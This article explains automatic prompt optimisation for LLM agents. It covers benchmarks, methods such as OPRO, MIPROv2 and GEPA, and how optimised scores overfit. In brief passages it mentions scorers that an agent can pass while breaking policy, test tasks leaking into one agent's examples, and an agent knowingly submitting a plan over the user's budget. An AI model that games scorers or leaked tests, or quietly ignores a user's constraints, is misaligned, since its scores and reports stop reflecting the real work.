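# Automatic prompt optimisation for LLM agents: how it works, how it overfits, and what the scores mean

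## What does it mean to optimise an agent's prompt against a score?

In automatic prompt optimisation, a program writes the instructions, or prompt, for a language model. The program tries many versions of the prompt on a set of tasks, scores the results and keeps the version with the best score. The model's weights, the numbers that training produced, stay fixed. Researchers increasingly apply the method to agents, which are language models that work on a task over many steps, calling tools such as a flight search or a command line and reading the results before choosing the next step. Until recently, developers mostly improved agents by hand, reading the records of failed runs, working out what had gone wrong and making the changes (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*).

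### One task, from request to score

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark, which is a collection of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. Each task is a travel request. In one, someone wants to travel alone from Detroit to San Diego for three days in March 2022 with $3,000 to spend.

The agent receives this request together with a prompt that describes the model as a proficient planner. Under the prompt's rules, every flight, restaurant and hotel must come from the data supplied, the plan must follow the format of a worked example, and the details must agree with common sense. The prompt also explains how the model can check the price of one day's plan or submit the finished plan. In this simplified mode of the benchmark, the prompt already contains the relevant flights and hotels. In the full mode, the agent first has to find them in nearly four million records,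 using six search tools.

The target model is the language model that receives all this. The harness is everything around it: the prompt, the tools, any memory the agent keeps between steps, and the control code that carries out the model's actions and returns the results.

In the run that Xie and colleagues print, the agent priced the three days at $1,412, $721 and $1,114, for a total of $3,247. It picked a cheaper lunch for the last day, then a cheaper breakfast, which brought the total down to $3,216. It then reasoned that a small overrun might be acceptable and submitted the plan. It had changed only the meals, although most of the money went on the flights and the hotel. A complete run like this is called a rollout. Because the model samples its words partly at random, a second rollout on the same request can end differently.

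The scorer is the test program or judging model that turns a rollout into a score. In TravelPlanner, GPT-4-Turbo, a language model, first copies the plan's transport, meals, sights and lodging into a structured form, and scripts then check the entries. Eight of the checks concern common sense, such as whether the plan repeats a restaurant or books a hotel for less than its minimum stay. The rest concern what the traveller asked for, which in this case is only the budget. A plan passes only if it meets every constraint, so a trip that costs $216 too much scores zero even if it meets all the others.

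A scorer that gave partial credit would produce much higher scores. In the simplified mode, with a plainer prompt, GPT-4-Turbo met 80.6% of the commonsense constraints and 44.3% of the travellers' own constraints across 1,000 test requests, but only 4.4% of its plans met every constraint. Optimising a prompt for the share of constraints met could therefore raise that share for a long time without producing any more usable plans.

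The Detroit prompt has no instruction for what to do when a plan is over budget. Someone who had read the rollout might add, "If the total is over budget, change the flight or the hotel before the meals, and do not submit until the total fits." To find out whether this helps, they would run the agent again on many requests and compare the scores. Optimisers automate both writing the instruction and testing it.

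### The objective, and what stands in for it

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, write the problem as a formula in which the whole harness may vary. For a prompt alone, with the rest of the harness fixed, it becomes

$$\max_{p}\; J(M,p), \qquad J(M,p)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{X},\;\tau\sim\pi_{M,p}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(\tau,x)\,\big]$$

Here M is the target model, p the prompt, x a task from the distribution 𝒳 of tasks that matter, τ a rollout that the agent produces on that task, and r the score. The goal is to find the prompt with the highest expected score, averaged over the tasks in 𝒳 and the rollouts the agent might produce on each one.

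Nobody can compute J, since that would take every travel request anyone might make. What optimisers maximise in practice is an average over n particular tasks with m rollouts on each, which Wang and colleagues set beside the ideal:

$$\hat J(p)=\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} r(\tau_{ij},x_i)$$

Both n and m tend to be small, because rollouts cost money. With 45 tasks and one rollout each, changing the outcome of a single run moves the score by 2.2 percentage points. More rollouts per task average out the agent's randomness, but they don't correct for an unrepresentative set of tasks. If many of the 45 requests happen to have cheap flights and expensive hotels, a prompt that suits such trips will score higher than it would on a representative set of requests.

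When each rollout either passes or fails, this average is called pass@1, the average share of tasks solved in a single attempt. Pass@k is the expected share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts. Two agents with the same pass@1 can have different pass@k. For example, if one agent has a 50% chance of solving each task and another always solves the same half of the tasks and never the rest, both have a pass@1 of 50%. With two independent attempts per task, pass@2 is 75% for the first agent and 50% for the second.

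### The loop

Nearly all optimisers share a loop of running, scoring, proposing and selecting, though they differ a good deal in how they search. The optimiser begins with a starting prompt, usually written by a person, and runs the agent with it on a batch of tasks. The scorer marks the rollouts. A language model, the proposer model, then writes new versions of the prompt, known as candidates. Some optimisers give the proposer model only earlier prompts and their scores, while others also supply transcripts of what the agent did. The optimiser runs and scores the candidates, keeps the promising ones and repeats the loop. At the end it returns the candidate with the best score. Wang and colleagues also ran the loop without a scorer, so they had no scores to select on and took the last version.

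Each round requires complete runs of the agent, called rollouts. Wang and colleagues allowed five versions and one rollout per task for each version, which comes to 445 rollouts on a benchmark of 89 tasks. The optimisation budget is everything used to find the prompt: rollouts, tokens (the units of text that models read and write, and that providers charge for), candidate prompts, feedback on correctness, and human work.

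Many recent systems let the proposer model rewrite the tools and control code along with the prompt. Researchers call this harness optimisation or harness evolution. The loop is the same, but a gain from new control code does not show that a new prompt alone would have achieved as much.

### Search tasks, validation tasks, test tasks

If the final score comes from the same tasks that guided the search, nobody can tell whether the prompt is better or just contains hints about those tasks. Careful studies therefore divide their tasks into three sets. The optimiser may read the search tasks and their results while it writes candidate prompts. Scores on the validation tasks determine which candidate is chosen. Researchers use the test tasks only once, at the end, to score the chosen prompt. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) follows this rule strictly, selecting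 candidates by validation score and never showing test results to the optimiser. If a prompt scores higher on the tasks used for optimisation but not on new tasks, it has overfitted.

The optimiser uses validation scores repeatedly to choose a prompt, so they are not an independent measure of how good that prompt is. *RLPE* (2026) describes how two well-known optimisers do this. GEPA scores each accepted candidate on the validation tasks and returns the one with the highest score, while TextGrad re-scores the prompt after each edit and undoes any edit that lowered the score. Because the winner's validation score is the best of many tries, separate test tasks are needed to measure its performance.

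Keeping test tasks out of an agent's development takes discipline. According to the page *TAU-bench Airline*, the maintainers of HAL, an agent leaderboard at Princeton, withdrew all results for one agent in December 2025 because its file of worked examples contained test tasks. By contrast, *Bellman Language Models* (2026) divided a pool of 2,285 simulated telecom-support tasks before any development began. The researchers froze each version of their control code, recorded a fingerprint of it, and only then drew the test tasks using a public source of random numbers. When a test exposed a flaw, they put the fix into a new version, drew new tasks for it and kept the old result.

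Test tasks can also differ in how new they are to the optimiser. *Turbo Harness* (2026) tested on software issues that the optimiser had not seen, but they came from the same code repositories as the search tasks. The paper warns that its results do not cover unfamiliar repositories. Where a benchmark allowed it, *AutoSaddler* (2026) took its test tasks from repositories or simulated users that never appeared in the search.

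Splitting a small benchmark leaves few tasks in each set, so a single task can dominate the average. For this reason, *VeRO* (2026) did not split one benchmark's 137 usable tasks into three sets. On another benchmark, it used no validation tasks and chose the winner by its score on the search tasks, accepting the risk of overfitting. That choice is defensible, but it makes the test score the only one worth reading.

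### The benchmarks that recur

Two of the common benchmarks test planning, which *PLANET* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines as building a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal within constraints. One is TravelPlanner. The other is *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), which takes puzzles from the older field of automated planning. In Blocksworld the model must restack coloured blocks, moving one at a time. In Logistics it must route packages by truck and plane. Eight kinds of question test different skills, from writing a plan to predicting what a given plan would do. For the planning questions, a validator program checks whether the model's plan works. Some versions replace the names of objects and actions with misleading words or random strings, so that everyday knowledge about blocks and trucks doesn't help. PlanBench is not fully an agent benchmark,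 since the model answers in one go without tools.

AppWorld tests an agent as a personal assistant. According to *ProST* (2025), the agent writes code that calls 457 functions across nine simulated applications, including Gmail, Spotify and Venmo, and one of the two test sets involves applications that the other tasks do not use. The scorer checks the final state of the applications. The 750 tasks come from 250 templates; *AppWorld-UL* (2026) gives the example of a shirt order in which only the colour and size change. The benchmark is therefore less varied than its task count suggests. A task counts as solved only if all its checks pass, but *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026), which trains the model's weights, used the share of checks passed as its training signal and reported the all-or-nothing score.

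*τ-bench* (also written tau-bench; Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests an agent on customer service for a shop or an airline. A second language model plays the customer, and the agent must follow a written policy while it changes orders or bookings in a database. The scorer compares the final database with the one correct outcome and checks the agent's messages for required facts. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can still pass if it breaks the policy by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes a successor, τ²-bench, which adds telecom support tasks in which both the agent and the customer can use tools.

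Terminal-Bench gives the agent a command line and a task such as compiling code, training a model or repairing a misconfigured system. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each task consists of an instruction, an isolated software environment, a reference solution and a set of tests, which are used to score the agent's work.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Official division |
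|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | 1,225 requests | 45 training, 180 validation, 1,000 test |
| PlanBench | 600 Blocksworld and 285 Logistics problems, expanded to about 26,250 prompts | None |
| AppWorld | 750 | 105 training, 60 development, 168 normal test, 417 challenge test |
| τ-bench, retail | 115 for testing | 100 training, 20 validation, 115 test |
| τ-bench, airline | 50 | None |
| τ²-bench | Retail, airline and 114 telecom tasks | Training and test; the test part has 40 retail, 20 airline and 40 telecom tasks |
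| Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1 | 89 | None |

The AppWorld figures come from its original paper. *When Should Agents Think?* (2026) reports only 90 training and 57 development tasks in the downloaded version.

When a benchmark has no official split, researchers either make their own or do without one. *RLPE* divided PlanBench into 979 search, 601 validation and 600 test questions. *Trajectory2Gym* (2026) used the same 50 airline tasks to build its training material and to evaluate, and labels the result as performance on seen tasks. For Terminal-Bench, Wang and colleagues used 45 tasks for search, 10 for validation and 34 for testing. *Turbo Harness* used 45 for search, 44 for testing and none for validation. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) used 36 for search and 53 for testing. Two test scores on Terminal-Bench can therefore come from largely different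 tasks.

The benchmark's version also matters. Terminal-Bench 2.1 repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. According to the release note for version 4.0, eight tasks were removed and 19 fixed since the previous version. The benchmark will keep changing, and its major version number will increase whenever old results need to be rerun.

### Three claims that a higher score might support

Suppose an optimiser adds the sentence about flights and hotels to the Detroit prompt, and the pass rate goes up. The most modest conclusion is that the target model with this prompt now does better on these requests. Even that conclusion requires enough rollouts to rule out luck.

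A stronger claim is that the system does better on new requests of the same kind, which is what anyone who wants to use the agent cares about. Only results on tasks that were not used to search for the prompt or to choose it can support this claim.

The most ambitious claim is that the model is more able than people had thought, and could have kept to a budget all along with a better starting prompt. Getting a model to show an ability it already has is called elicitation. A higher average score cannot establish this claim by itself because, as Kim and colleagues point out, equal gains can come from putting already correct answers into the format the scorer requires or from solving tasks the agent had previously failed. In TravelPlanner, Xie and colleagues meant the commonsense checks to show whether an agent follows such rules without being told them. A prompt that lists all eight rules may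 well raise the score, but the score then measures how well the model follows a list of rules.

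## How do optimisers that see only scores find better prompts?

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers built several optimisers that judge a prompt by its score alone. The proposer model may receive a few example tasks with their correct answers, but no person or model explains why a prompt failed. Researchers now use APE, OPRO, EvoPrompt and Promptbreeder mainly as baselines for new methods, while MIPROv2 is still widely used. Most of the original experiments used questions that a model answers in a single response, so they are better evidence of how the search works than of what it does for agents.

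### APE: many guesses and a filter

*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer), which needs no starting prompt. For a task such as giving the opposite of a word, a language model receives five inputs with their correct outputs. The surrounding text describes a friend who produced these outputs by following an instruction, and ends with "The instruction was". Each continuation the model writes is a candidate prompt, so sampling many times gives a pool of candidates.

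APE then runs the target model with every candidate on a small random set of examples. The score is either the share of correct answers or the log probability that the target model assigns to the correct answer. The log probability can separate two prompts that both fail. To limit the compute used on poor candidates, APE keeps only those that score above a threshold, tests them on fresh examples and updates their average scores. It repeats this until only a few remain, then scores those on all the examples.

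In an optional last step, the model writes new instructions similar in meaning to the best candidates, and the filter runs again. Zhou and colleagues found that this improved the pool as a whole but rarely its best member, so they left it out by default. On 24 simple language tasks, the chosen prompts did at least as well as human-written ones.

A prompt can score highly without making sense. *BayesPO* (2026), which uses APE's output as the starting point for a newer optimiser, prints the best prompt that APE found for turning active sentences into passive ones. That prompt, which reached 100% accuracy, names the task and then ends mid-sentence with "it seems that my friend did not follow the".

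### OPRO: a list of past prompts and their scores

APE uses the scores only to remove candidates. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting), which also shows them to the proposer model. OPRO builds a text that lists the 20 best instructions so far, each with its accuracy, from worst to best. The text then gives three example problems with answers and asks for a new instruction that differs from the old ones and scores as high as possible. The program submits this text eight times, scores the eight new instructions, updates the list and repeats, by default for 200 steps.

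Sorting the earlier prompts from worst to best worked better than the reverse or a random order, possibly because language models imitate most closely what they read last. Removing either the scores or the example problems made the results worse.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one search began with "Let's solve the problem", which scored 60.5% on the search problems. By the sixth step it had found "Let's do the math!", which scored 78.2%. At step 107 it found the best-known instruction, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." With Google's PaLM 2-L as the target model, that instruction scored 80.2% on the test problems, compared with 71.8% for the human-written "Let's think step by step." But the paper reports the instruction with the highest test accuracy for each pair of models, so the 80.2% is probably a little too high.

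Yang and colleagues also tested whether the history of scores helped. When the proposer model wrote 50 instructions at once, without the loop, none beat the starting prompt, which scored 60.8% on the test problems. The loop found "Let's do the math!", which scored 76.3% on the test problems, after fewer than 50 candidates. Iteration had added little to APE, but APE's model only paraphrased good prompts and was never shown their scores.

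Prompts are hard to improve without testing them, because people can't predict how wording will affect accuracy. On GSM8K, "Let's think step by step." scored 71.8% and "Let's solve the problem together." scored 60.5%, but a sentence combining the two, "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step.", scored 49.4%.

OPRO is still in use. *Embedding by Elicitation* (2026) made it the main iterative baseline, alongside simplified versions of APE and Promptbreeder.

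### Choosing without validation tasks

By default, OPRO sets no validation examples aside and chooses the instruction with the highest accuracy on the examples that guided the search. Yang and colleagues argue that overfitting does little harm to this choice if all candidates overfit to a similar extent, because every score is then too high but the order is still right. To test this, they divided the examples of two tasks into equal search, validation and test sets and measured validation accuracy every three steps. It rose and fell with search accuracy. These curves are averages over three repetitions, so they show that the search improved instructions overall, but not that the top-scoring instruction in a particular run was the best one available.

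The same analysis reports that search accuracy was often 5 to 20 points above test accuracy. The detailed figures come from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 reasoning tasks with up to 250 examples each, of which OPRO used a fifth for search and the rest for testing. With PaLM 2-L as the target model and an empty starting prompt, averaging the published figures over the 23 tasks gives the following:

| | Search examples | Test examples |
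|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 54.6% | 54.9% |
| OPRO's instruction | 81.8% | 73.2% |
| Gain | 27.2 points | 18.3 points |

The empty prompt did equally well on both sets, so the search examples were not easier on average. About a third of the apparent gain failed to carry over to new examples of the same task. The remaining gain was still large, though an empty prompt is easy to beat.

Results on individual tasks varied widely around the average. On a task about counting objects, accuracy rose from 28% to 84% on the search examples and from 27% to 86.5% on the test examples, with no sign of overfitting. On a task that asks who holds which ball after a series of swaps, search accuracy rose from 14% to 32%, but test accuracy fell from 23.5% to 16.5%. The winning instruction for that task states which colours three named players hold and adds, "They are all happy with their new balls." These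 details come from one puzzle and don't help with the others. "Let's think step by step." would have scored 61.5% on the same test examples.

To narrow the gap between search and test accuracy, Yang and colleagues suggest using a larger search set and fewer steps.

### Evolution: EvoPrompt and Promptbreeder

Evolutionary optimisers keep a population of prompts and use the scores to decide which ones survive and reproduce. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *EvoPrompt*, start from human-written prompts mixed with some that a model has generated. In their genetic version, the program draws two parents at random. If prompt i has score s_i, its chance of being drawn is

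$$p_i=\frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}$$

so a prompt that scores 80% is twice as likely to become a parent as one that scores 40%. A language model combines parts of both parents, which is crossover, and then alters the wording of the result, which is mutation. Once there are as many new prompts as old ones, the program pools them and keeps the better half, judged on validation tasks.

A second version imitates differential evolution, a numerical method that makes a new vector from three old ones: y = a + F(b − c), where F is a scaling factor. Sentences can't be subtracted like vectors, so the language model finds the parts in which two random prompts differ, rewrites only those parts and combines them with the best prompt so far. It then crosses the result with an existing prompt and replaces that prompt if the new one scores higher. The idea is to keep wording that two surviving prompts share, because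 it is probably useful. On one classification task, rewriting the shared wording too lowered accuracy from 75.6% to 69.9%.

Human-written prompts averaged 71.1% across seven classification tasks with Alpaca-7b, a small open model. APE averaged 73.8%, EvoPrompt's genetic version 76.3% and its differential version 77.1%. EvoPrompt's gains depend on the starting prompts, because it gives the proposer model no example tasks. When Yang and colleagues started both versions from two generic prompts on GSM8K, accuracy fell. *Select Smarter, Not More* (2026) reports the same problem on mathematics tasks, where searches ended with phrases such as "Let's solve the problem."

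*Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) also evolves the instructions for changing prompts. It uses a population of 50 units. Each unit holds two task prompts, which the target model receives one after the other, and a mutation prompt such as "Make a variant of the prompt." The program pairs the units at random, scores them on 100 questions and replaces the loser of each pair with a mutated copy of the winner. A run typically lasts 20 to 30 generations.

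For each copy, the program picks one of nine kinds of mutation. Some apply the unit's mutation prompt to a task prompt. One generates new hints from the problem description without using the existing prompts, and another infers an instruction from a correct solution, much as APE does. Two kinds, called hypermutation, write a new mutation prompt and then apply it to the task prompt. Mutation prompts have no score of their own, so they last only if the task prompts they produce win. After any of these steps, there is a 10% chance of crossover, in which a task prompt from another unit replaces the new one.

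On GSM8K, Promptbreeder reached 83.9% with PaLM 2-L, ahead of OPRO's 80.2%. The winning prompt was the word "SOLUTION" followed by a stray quotation mark. On a hate-speech task, two long evolved prompts scored 89%, compared with 80% for a one-line human prompt. Removing any of the steps in which the model rewrites its own prompts or mutation prompts lowered scores in nearly all cases.

Fernando and colleagues also tried listing prompts with their scores, as OPRO does. They report that the model did not interpret the scores correctly and copied entries from the list, so they left the scores out. In OPRO's tests, which used the same proposer model, PaLM 2-L, including the scores helped. The layout of the list may explain the different results, but neither paper establishes why they differ.

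### MIPROv2: searching over combinations

APE, OPRO and EvoPrompt each optimise a single prompt, and Promptbreeder usually optimises a pair that the model receives in a fixed order. An agent may have several prompts with different jobs, such as writing search queries and drafting the answer. Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024) designed MIPRO for this case in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*. They call each step with its own prompt a module, and they assume that a score exists only for the final result. The current version, MIPROv2, is part of DSPy, a software framework for building programs from language-model calls, and works in three stages.

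The first stage collects demonstrations, which are worked examples placed in a prompt. The optimiser runs the whole program on search tasks and keeps the runs whose final score passes a threshold. Each module's input and output in a successful run then becomes a possible demonstration for that module. This is called bootstrapping because the program generates its own examples, so nobody has to label the intermediate steps. But a run can succeed despite a poor step, which then becomes an example to follow.

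In the second stage, a proposer model writes several instructions for each module. It receives a summary of the data, a description of the program, some bootstrapped demonstrations and a general tip about writing prompts.

The third stage looks for the best combination. In the "heavy" setting, which *PrefPO* (2026) used, there are 18 instructions and 18 sets of demonstrations. That gives 324 combinations for one module and 104,976 for two, far too many to try. MIPROv2 therefore fits a surrogate model, a cheap statistical model that predicts from past trials which combinations will score well. The original MIPRO used a tree-structured Parzen estimator. It sorts past trials into high-scoring and low-scoring groups, estimates how common a combination c is in each, and favours combinations for which this ratio is large:

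$$\frac{P(c\mid\text{high score})}{P(c\mid\text{low score})}$$

Suppose an agent has one prompt for finding flights and another for writing the plan. If trials with a particular candidate flight prompt tend to score well whichever planning prompt is used with it, the estimator will choose that flight prompt more often. Each trial therefore provides evidence about both prompts. OPRO can be extended to several modules by listing the program's overall score beside each module's instruction, but a good instruction then gets a low score whenever another module fails.

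To save money, each trial scores a combination on a minibatch, a small random sample of tasks. These scores are noisy. With 25 tasks and a pass rate near 50%, the standard error is 10 percentage points. The optimiser therefore scores the combination with the best average so far on the full set at regular intervals. It can only choose a fully scored combination at the end. In MIPROv2, the full-set scores come from validation tasks, according to *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026).

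Opsahl-Ong and colleagues tested MIPRO on seven tasks, using the small model Llama-3-8B, 500 search examples per task and five runs of each method. MIPRO was the best method on five of the seven tasks. On HotPotQA, where the program has to combine facts from two Wikipedia articles, test accuracy rose from 36.1% to 46.4%. On HoVer, where it has to find the articles needed to check a claim, the test score rose from 25.3% to 39.0%. Scores on the search examples rose by 13.6 points for HotPotQA and 14.5 for HoVer, only slightly more than the test gains of 10.3 and 13.7. MIPRO overfitted much less than OPRO did in its experiments, and a likely reason is that MIPRO had ten times as many search examples as OPRO used on BIG-Bench Hard.

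Most of the HotPotQA gain came from the demonstrations. Optimising instructions alone reached at most 39.3%, while optimising demonstrations alone reached 46.2%. When the researchers added rules that made the required answer format depend on whether the answer was a person, a date or a place, instructions alone did better than demonstrations alone (14.6% against 10.4%), and both together scored 23.3%. Customer-service agents follow policies full of such conditional rules, so instructions may matter more for them than the ordinary HotPotQA result suggests. The starting prompt has to state the rules, though, because the optimisers were poor at inferring them from examples.

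In 2026, MIPROv2 is a common baseline, usually alongside GEPA, which reads transcripts as well as scores. Its gains can be small. On two benchmarks in *SAGE* (2026), it raised accuracy from 67.5% to 69.5% and from 70.7% to 72.3%. Results also vary from run to run. In *ClusterFewshot* (2026), three runs on a small flower-classification task scored 84%, 78% and 76%, a wider spread than either gain in *SAGE*.

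*MAS-PromptBench* (2026) applies it to teams of agents, treating each agent as a module and searching over all their prompts together. *MEMO* (2026) applies it to agents that play multi-turn games, but uses six proposed prompts and only ten trials, so the surrogate model has very little data to learn from.

### One number for a long rollout

MIPROv2's surrogate model can identify which of several prompts improved the score, but not which sentence in a prompt helped or at which step a rollout went wrong. Many agents have only one long prompt, so MIPROv2's main advantage largely disappears for them.

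In TravelPlanner, the Detroit plan scored zero for going over budget, and a plan that repeated a restaurant would also have scored zero. A prompt needs advice about changing flights and hotels to fix the overspending, and a reminder about restaurants to fix the repetition. An optimiser that receives only scores can't distinguish the two mistakes, so it has to propose changes more or less blindly and check whether the average score improves.

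Waiting is expensive when the score is noisy. Suppose an agent passes half its tasks and a new sentence would raise that to 55%. If n independent rollouts test each version, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times 0.25}{n}}$$

n must be 800 for the five-point gain to be twice that error. That is the number needed to judge one sentence, though running both versions on the same tasks reduces it somewhat. OPRO could run a great many trials because each one was a short answer. It scored eight instructions on about 260 GSM8K problems at each of 200 steps, which comes to more than 400,000 answers. Wang and colleagues' limit for Terminal-Bench was 445 rollouts.

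Yang and colleagues tried giving the proposer model failures as well as scores. They replaced OPRO's random example problems with problems that earlier instructions had got wrong, and the results were about the same. They concluded that the proposer model could not learn from the wrong cases alone why the answers were wrong, and they suggested giving it richer feedback on the errors.

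## How do optimisers that read the agent's transcripts work?

A language model can provide richer feedback by reading the failed runs and writing down what went wrong. The proposer model then edits the prompt to fix the problem. Researchers first did this in 2023, on questions that a model answers in one response. Agent transcripts contain much more to read because they record every tool call and result.

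### Critiques as directions

ProTeGi, the method in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (2023), runs the current prompt on a small batch of examples and asks a language model to describe the prompt's flaws. The researchers call this critique a textual gradient, by analogy with the gradient in neural network training, which is a list of numbers that shows how to change each weight to reduce the error. The model then edits the prompt to fix the flaws. For example, if the critique is that the prompt ignores sarcasm, the edit adds advice on sarcasm. ProTeGi uses this step in a beam search, which turns each surviving prompt into many new ones, keeps a fixed number of the best and repeats. The survey *Unleashing the potential of prompt engineering for large language models* (2023) cites gains of up to 31% over the starting prompts, on tasks such as detecting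 fake news.

*TextGrad* (2024) extends the idea to systems with several steps. Suppose one model call answers a question and a second evaluates the answer. TextGrad works backwards from the evaluation. It asks a model how the answer should change, then how the prompt should change to produce such an answer, and finally has a model rewrite the prompt. *Can Textual Gradient Work in Federated Learning?* (2025) compares this order to the chain rule in calculus. The comparison is loose, since each "gradient" is only a model's suggestion, and following it may not raise the score. The prompt printed in *PersonaAgent* (2025), for example, gives a model the conversation and the criticisms of its output, and asks it to explain how to improve the input.

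Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *PromptAgent*, addressed the risk that a search follows one bad piece of advice after another. They arranged the prompts in a tree, in which each branch is an edit that a model proposed after reading a batch of errors. To decide which branch to explore, PromptAgent uses a rule from Monte Carlo tree search, a method that game-playing programs use to look ahead. From prompt s it follows the edit a with the largest value of

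$$Q(s,a)+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s')}}$$

Q(s,a) is the average reward found so far by continuing from that edit, s′ is the prompt that the edit produces, N counts visits, and c sets how strongly the search favours rarely visited branches. The rewards are scores on examples kept separate from those that supply the errors. After reaching the end of a branch, the program updates Q for every edit along the way, so an edit gets credit for later improvements it makes possible. PromptAgent's prompts beat APE's by 9.1% with GPT-3.5 as the target model and by 7.7% with GPT-4.

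### GEPA: diagnosis with a varied pool

GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) is the transcript-reading optimiser that later work most often uses for comparison. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *GEPA*, combined written diagnosis with an evolutionary search that keeps prompts with different strengths. The algorithm uses search tasks to diagnose mistakes and to give each rewritten prompt a quick first test, and it uses validation tasks to choose the parents and the final prompt:

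```
score the starting prompt on every validation task; put it in the pool
repeat until the rollout budget runs out:
    leaders = candidates with the top score on at least one validation task
    drop any leader that another candidate dominates
    parent  = a random leader, weighted by the number of tasks it leads
    batch   = 3 search tasks
    run the parent on batch; keep transcripts, scores and written feedback
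    child   = a copy of the parent in which the proposer model,
              having read those records, rewrites one prompt
    run the child on the same batch
    if the child scores higher than the parent on batch:
        score the child on every validation task; add it to the pool
    now and then: merge two candidates that improved different prompts
return the candidate with the highest average validation score
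```

One candidate dominates another if it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. The candidates that no other candidate dominates form the Pareto set. GEPA's written feedback comes from a program that the researchers supply for each benchmark. On HoVer, for example, the program lists the articles the system found and those it still had to find.

In this invented example, a travel-planning agent has a single prompt, and the pool holds four versions of it. Each validation task has four constraints, and a plan's score is the share of them it meets.

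| Candidate | Task 1: tight budget | Task 2: long trip | Task 3: trip with a dog | Task 4: two cities | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: starting prompt | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B: A plus advice on costs | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| C: A plus advice on repeated restaurants | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| D: A plus advice on hotel rules | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

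A leads on no task, so it can't be a parent. D shares the lead on task 3, but B scores at least as high on every task and higher on tasks 1 and 4, so GEPA discards D too. B leads on three tasks and C on two, so GEPA picks B with probability 3/5 and C with probability 2/5. An optimiser that always started from the candidate with the best average score would never pick C.

Suppose GEPA picks C and runs it on three search tasks, where it scores 0.50, 1.00 and 0.50. In one transcript, the agent is $200 over budget and keeps swapping lunches. According to the written feedback, the plan breaks the budget and the hotel is the largest cost. After reading the transcript and feedback, the proposer model adds a line to C: "If the plan is over budget, look for a cheaper flight or hotel first." The new prompt, E, scores 0.75, 1.00 and 0.75 on the same three tasks. Its total of 2.50 is higher than C's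 2.00, so GEPA runs E on all four validation tasks.

E scores 1.00, 1.00, 0.50 and 0.75 there, an average of 0.81. It is strong on tight budgets, like B, and on long trips, like C. E now dominates C, so the next parent will be B or E, with equal probability. The cycle took ten rollouts, but would have taken only six if E had failed the test on the three search tasks.

That test uses few rollouts but is crude. If each rollout either passes or fails, and the parent and child both pass half the time, the child will still score higher than the parent across three tasks 34% of the time by luck. About a third of useless edits would therefore go on to full validation, which uses most of the rollouts. On HotPotQA, with 300 validation tasks, GEPA's 6,871 rollouts are enough to validate at most 21 new candidates.

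When an agent has several prompts, GEPA can merge two candidates that improved different ones. For example, if one candidate has a better prompt for finding flights and another has a better prompt for writing the plan, the merged candidate can have both. The two original candidates must share an ancestor and score at least as well as it did. If both have changed the same prompt, GEPA takes the version from the higher-scoring candidate. Merging added 1.1 points on average with GPT-4.1 Mini as the target model, but subtracted 2.5 points with Qwen3 8B, a small open model.

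### How GEPA compared with reinforcement learning and MIPROv2

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with MIPROv2 and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that changes the target model's weights. GRPO samples a group of rollouts for each task and makes those that beat the group's average more likely. The comparison used six benchmarks. HotPotQA and HoVer involve looking up Wikipedia articles, IFBench tests whether a model follows exact instructions about its output, and PUPA tests whether a model can get help from an outside model without revealing personal details. The other two are mathematics tests.

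These are the test scores with Qwen3 8B, in per cent, without merging:

| Benchmark | Search / validation / test tasks | Starting prompt | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | 150 / 300 / 300 | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench | 150 / 300 / 294 | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer | 150 / 300 / 300 | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
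| PUPA | 111 / 111 / 221 | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 | 45 / 45 / 30, five attempts each | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 368 in equal thirds | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA beat GRPO on five of the six benchmarks and by about six points on average. Its lead was 19 points on HotPotQA but only 0.7 points on LiveBench-Math, which is less than one question. On AIME, a school mathematics competition, GRPO won by six points, or about two of the 30 problems.

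Over whole runs, GEPA used between 3 and 13 times fewer rollouts than GRPO, which used 24,000 on every benchmark. Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA needed up to 35 times fewer, but that figure counts only the 678 rollouts it took to find its best prompt on IFBench. The full search took 3,593 rollouts, because nobody could know after 678 that it wouldn't find a better prompt.

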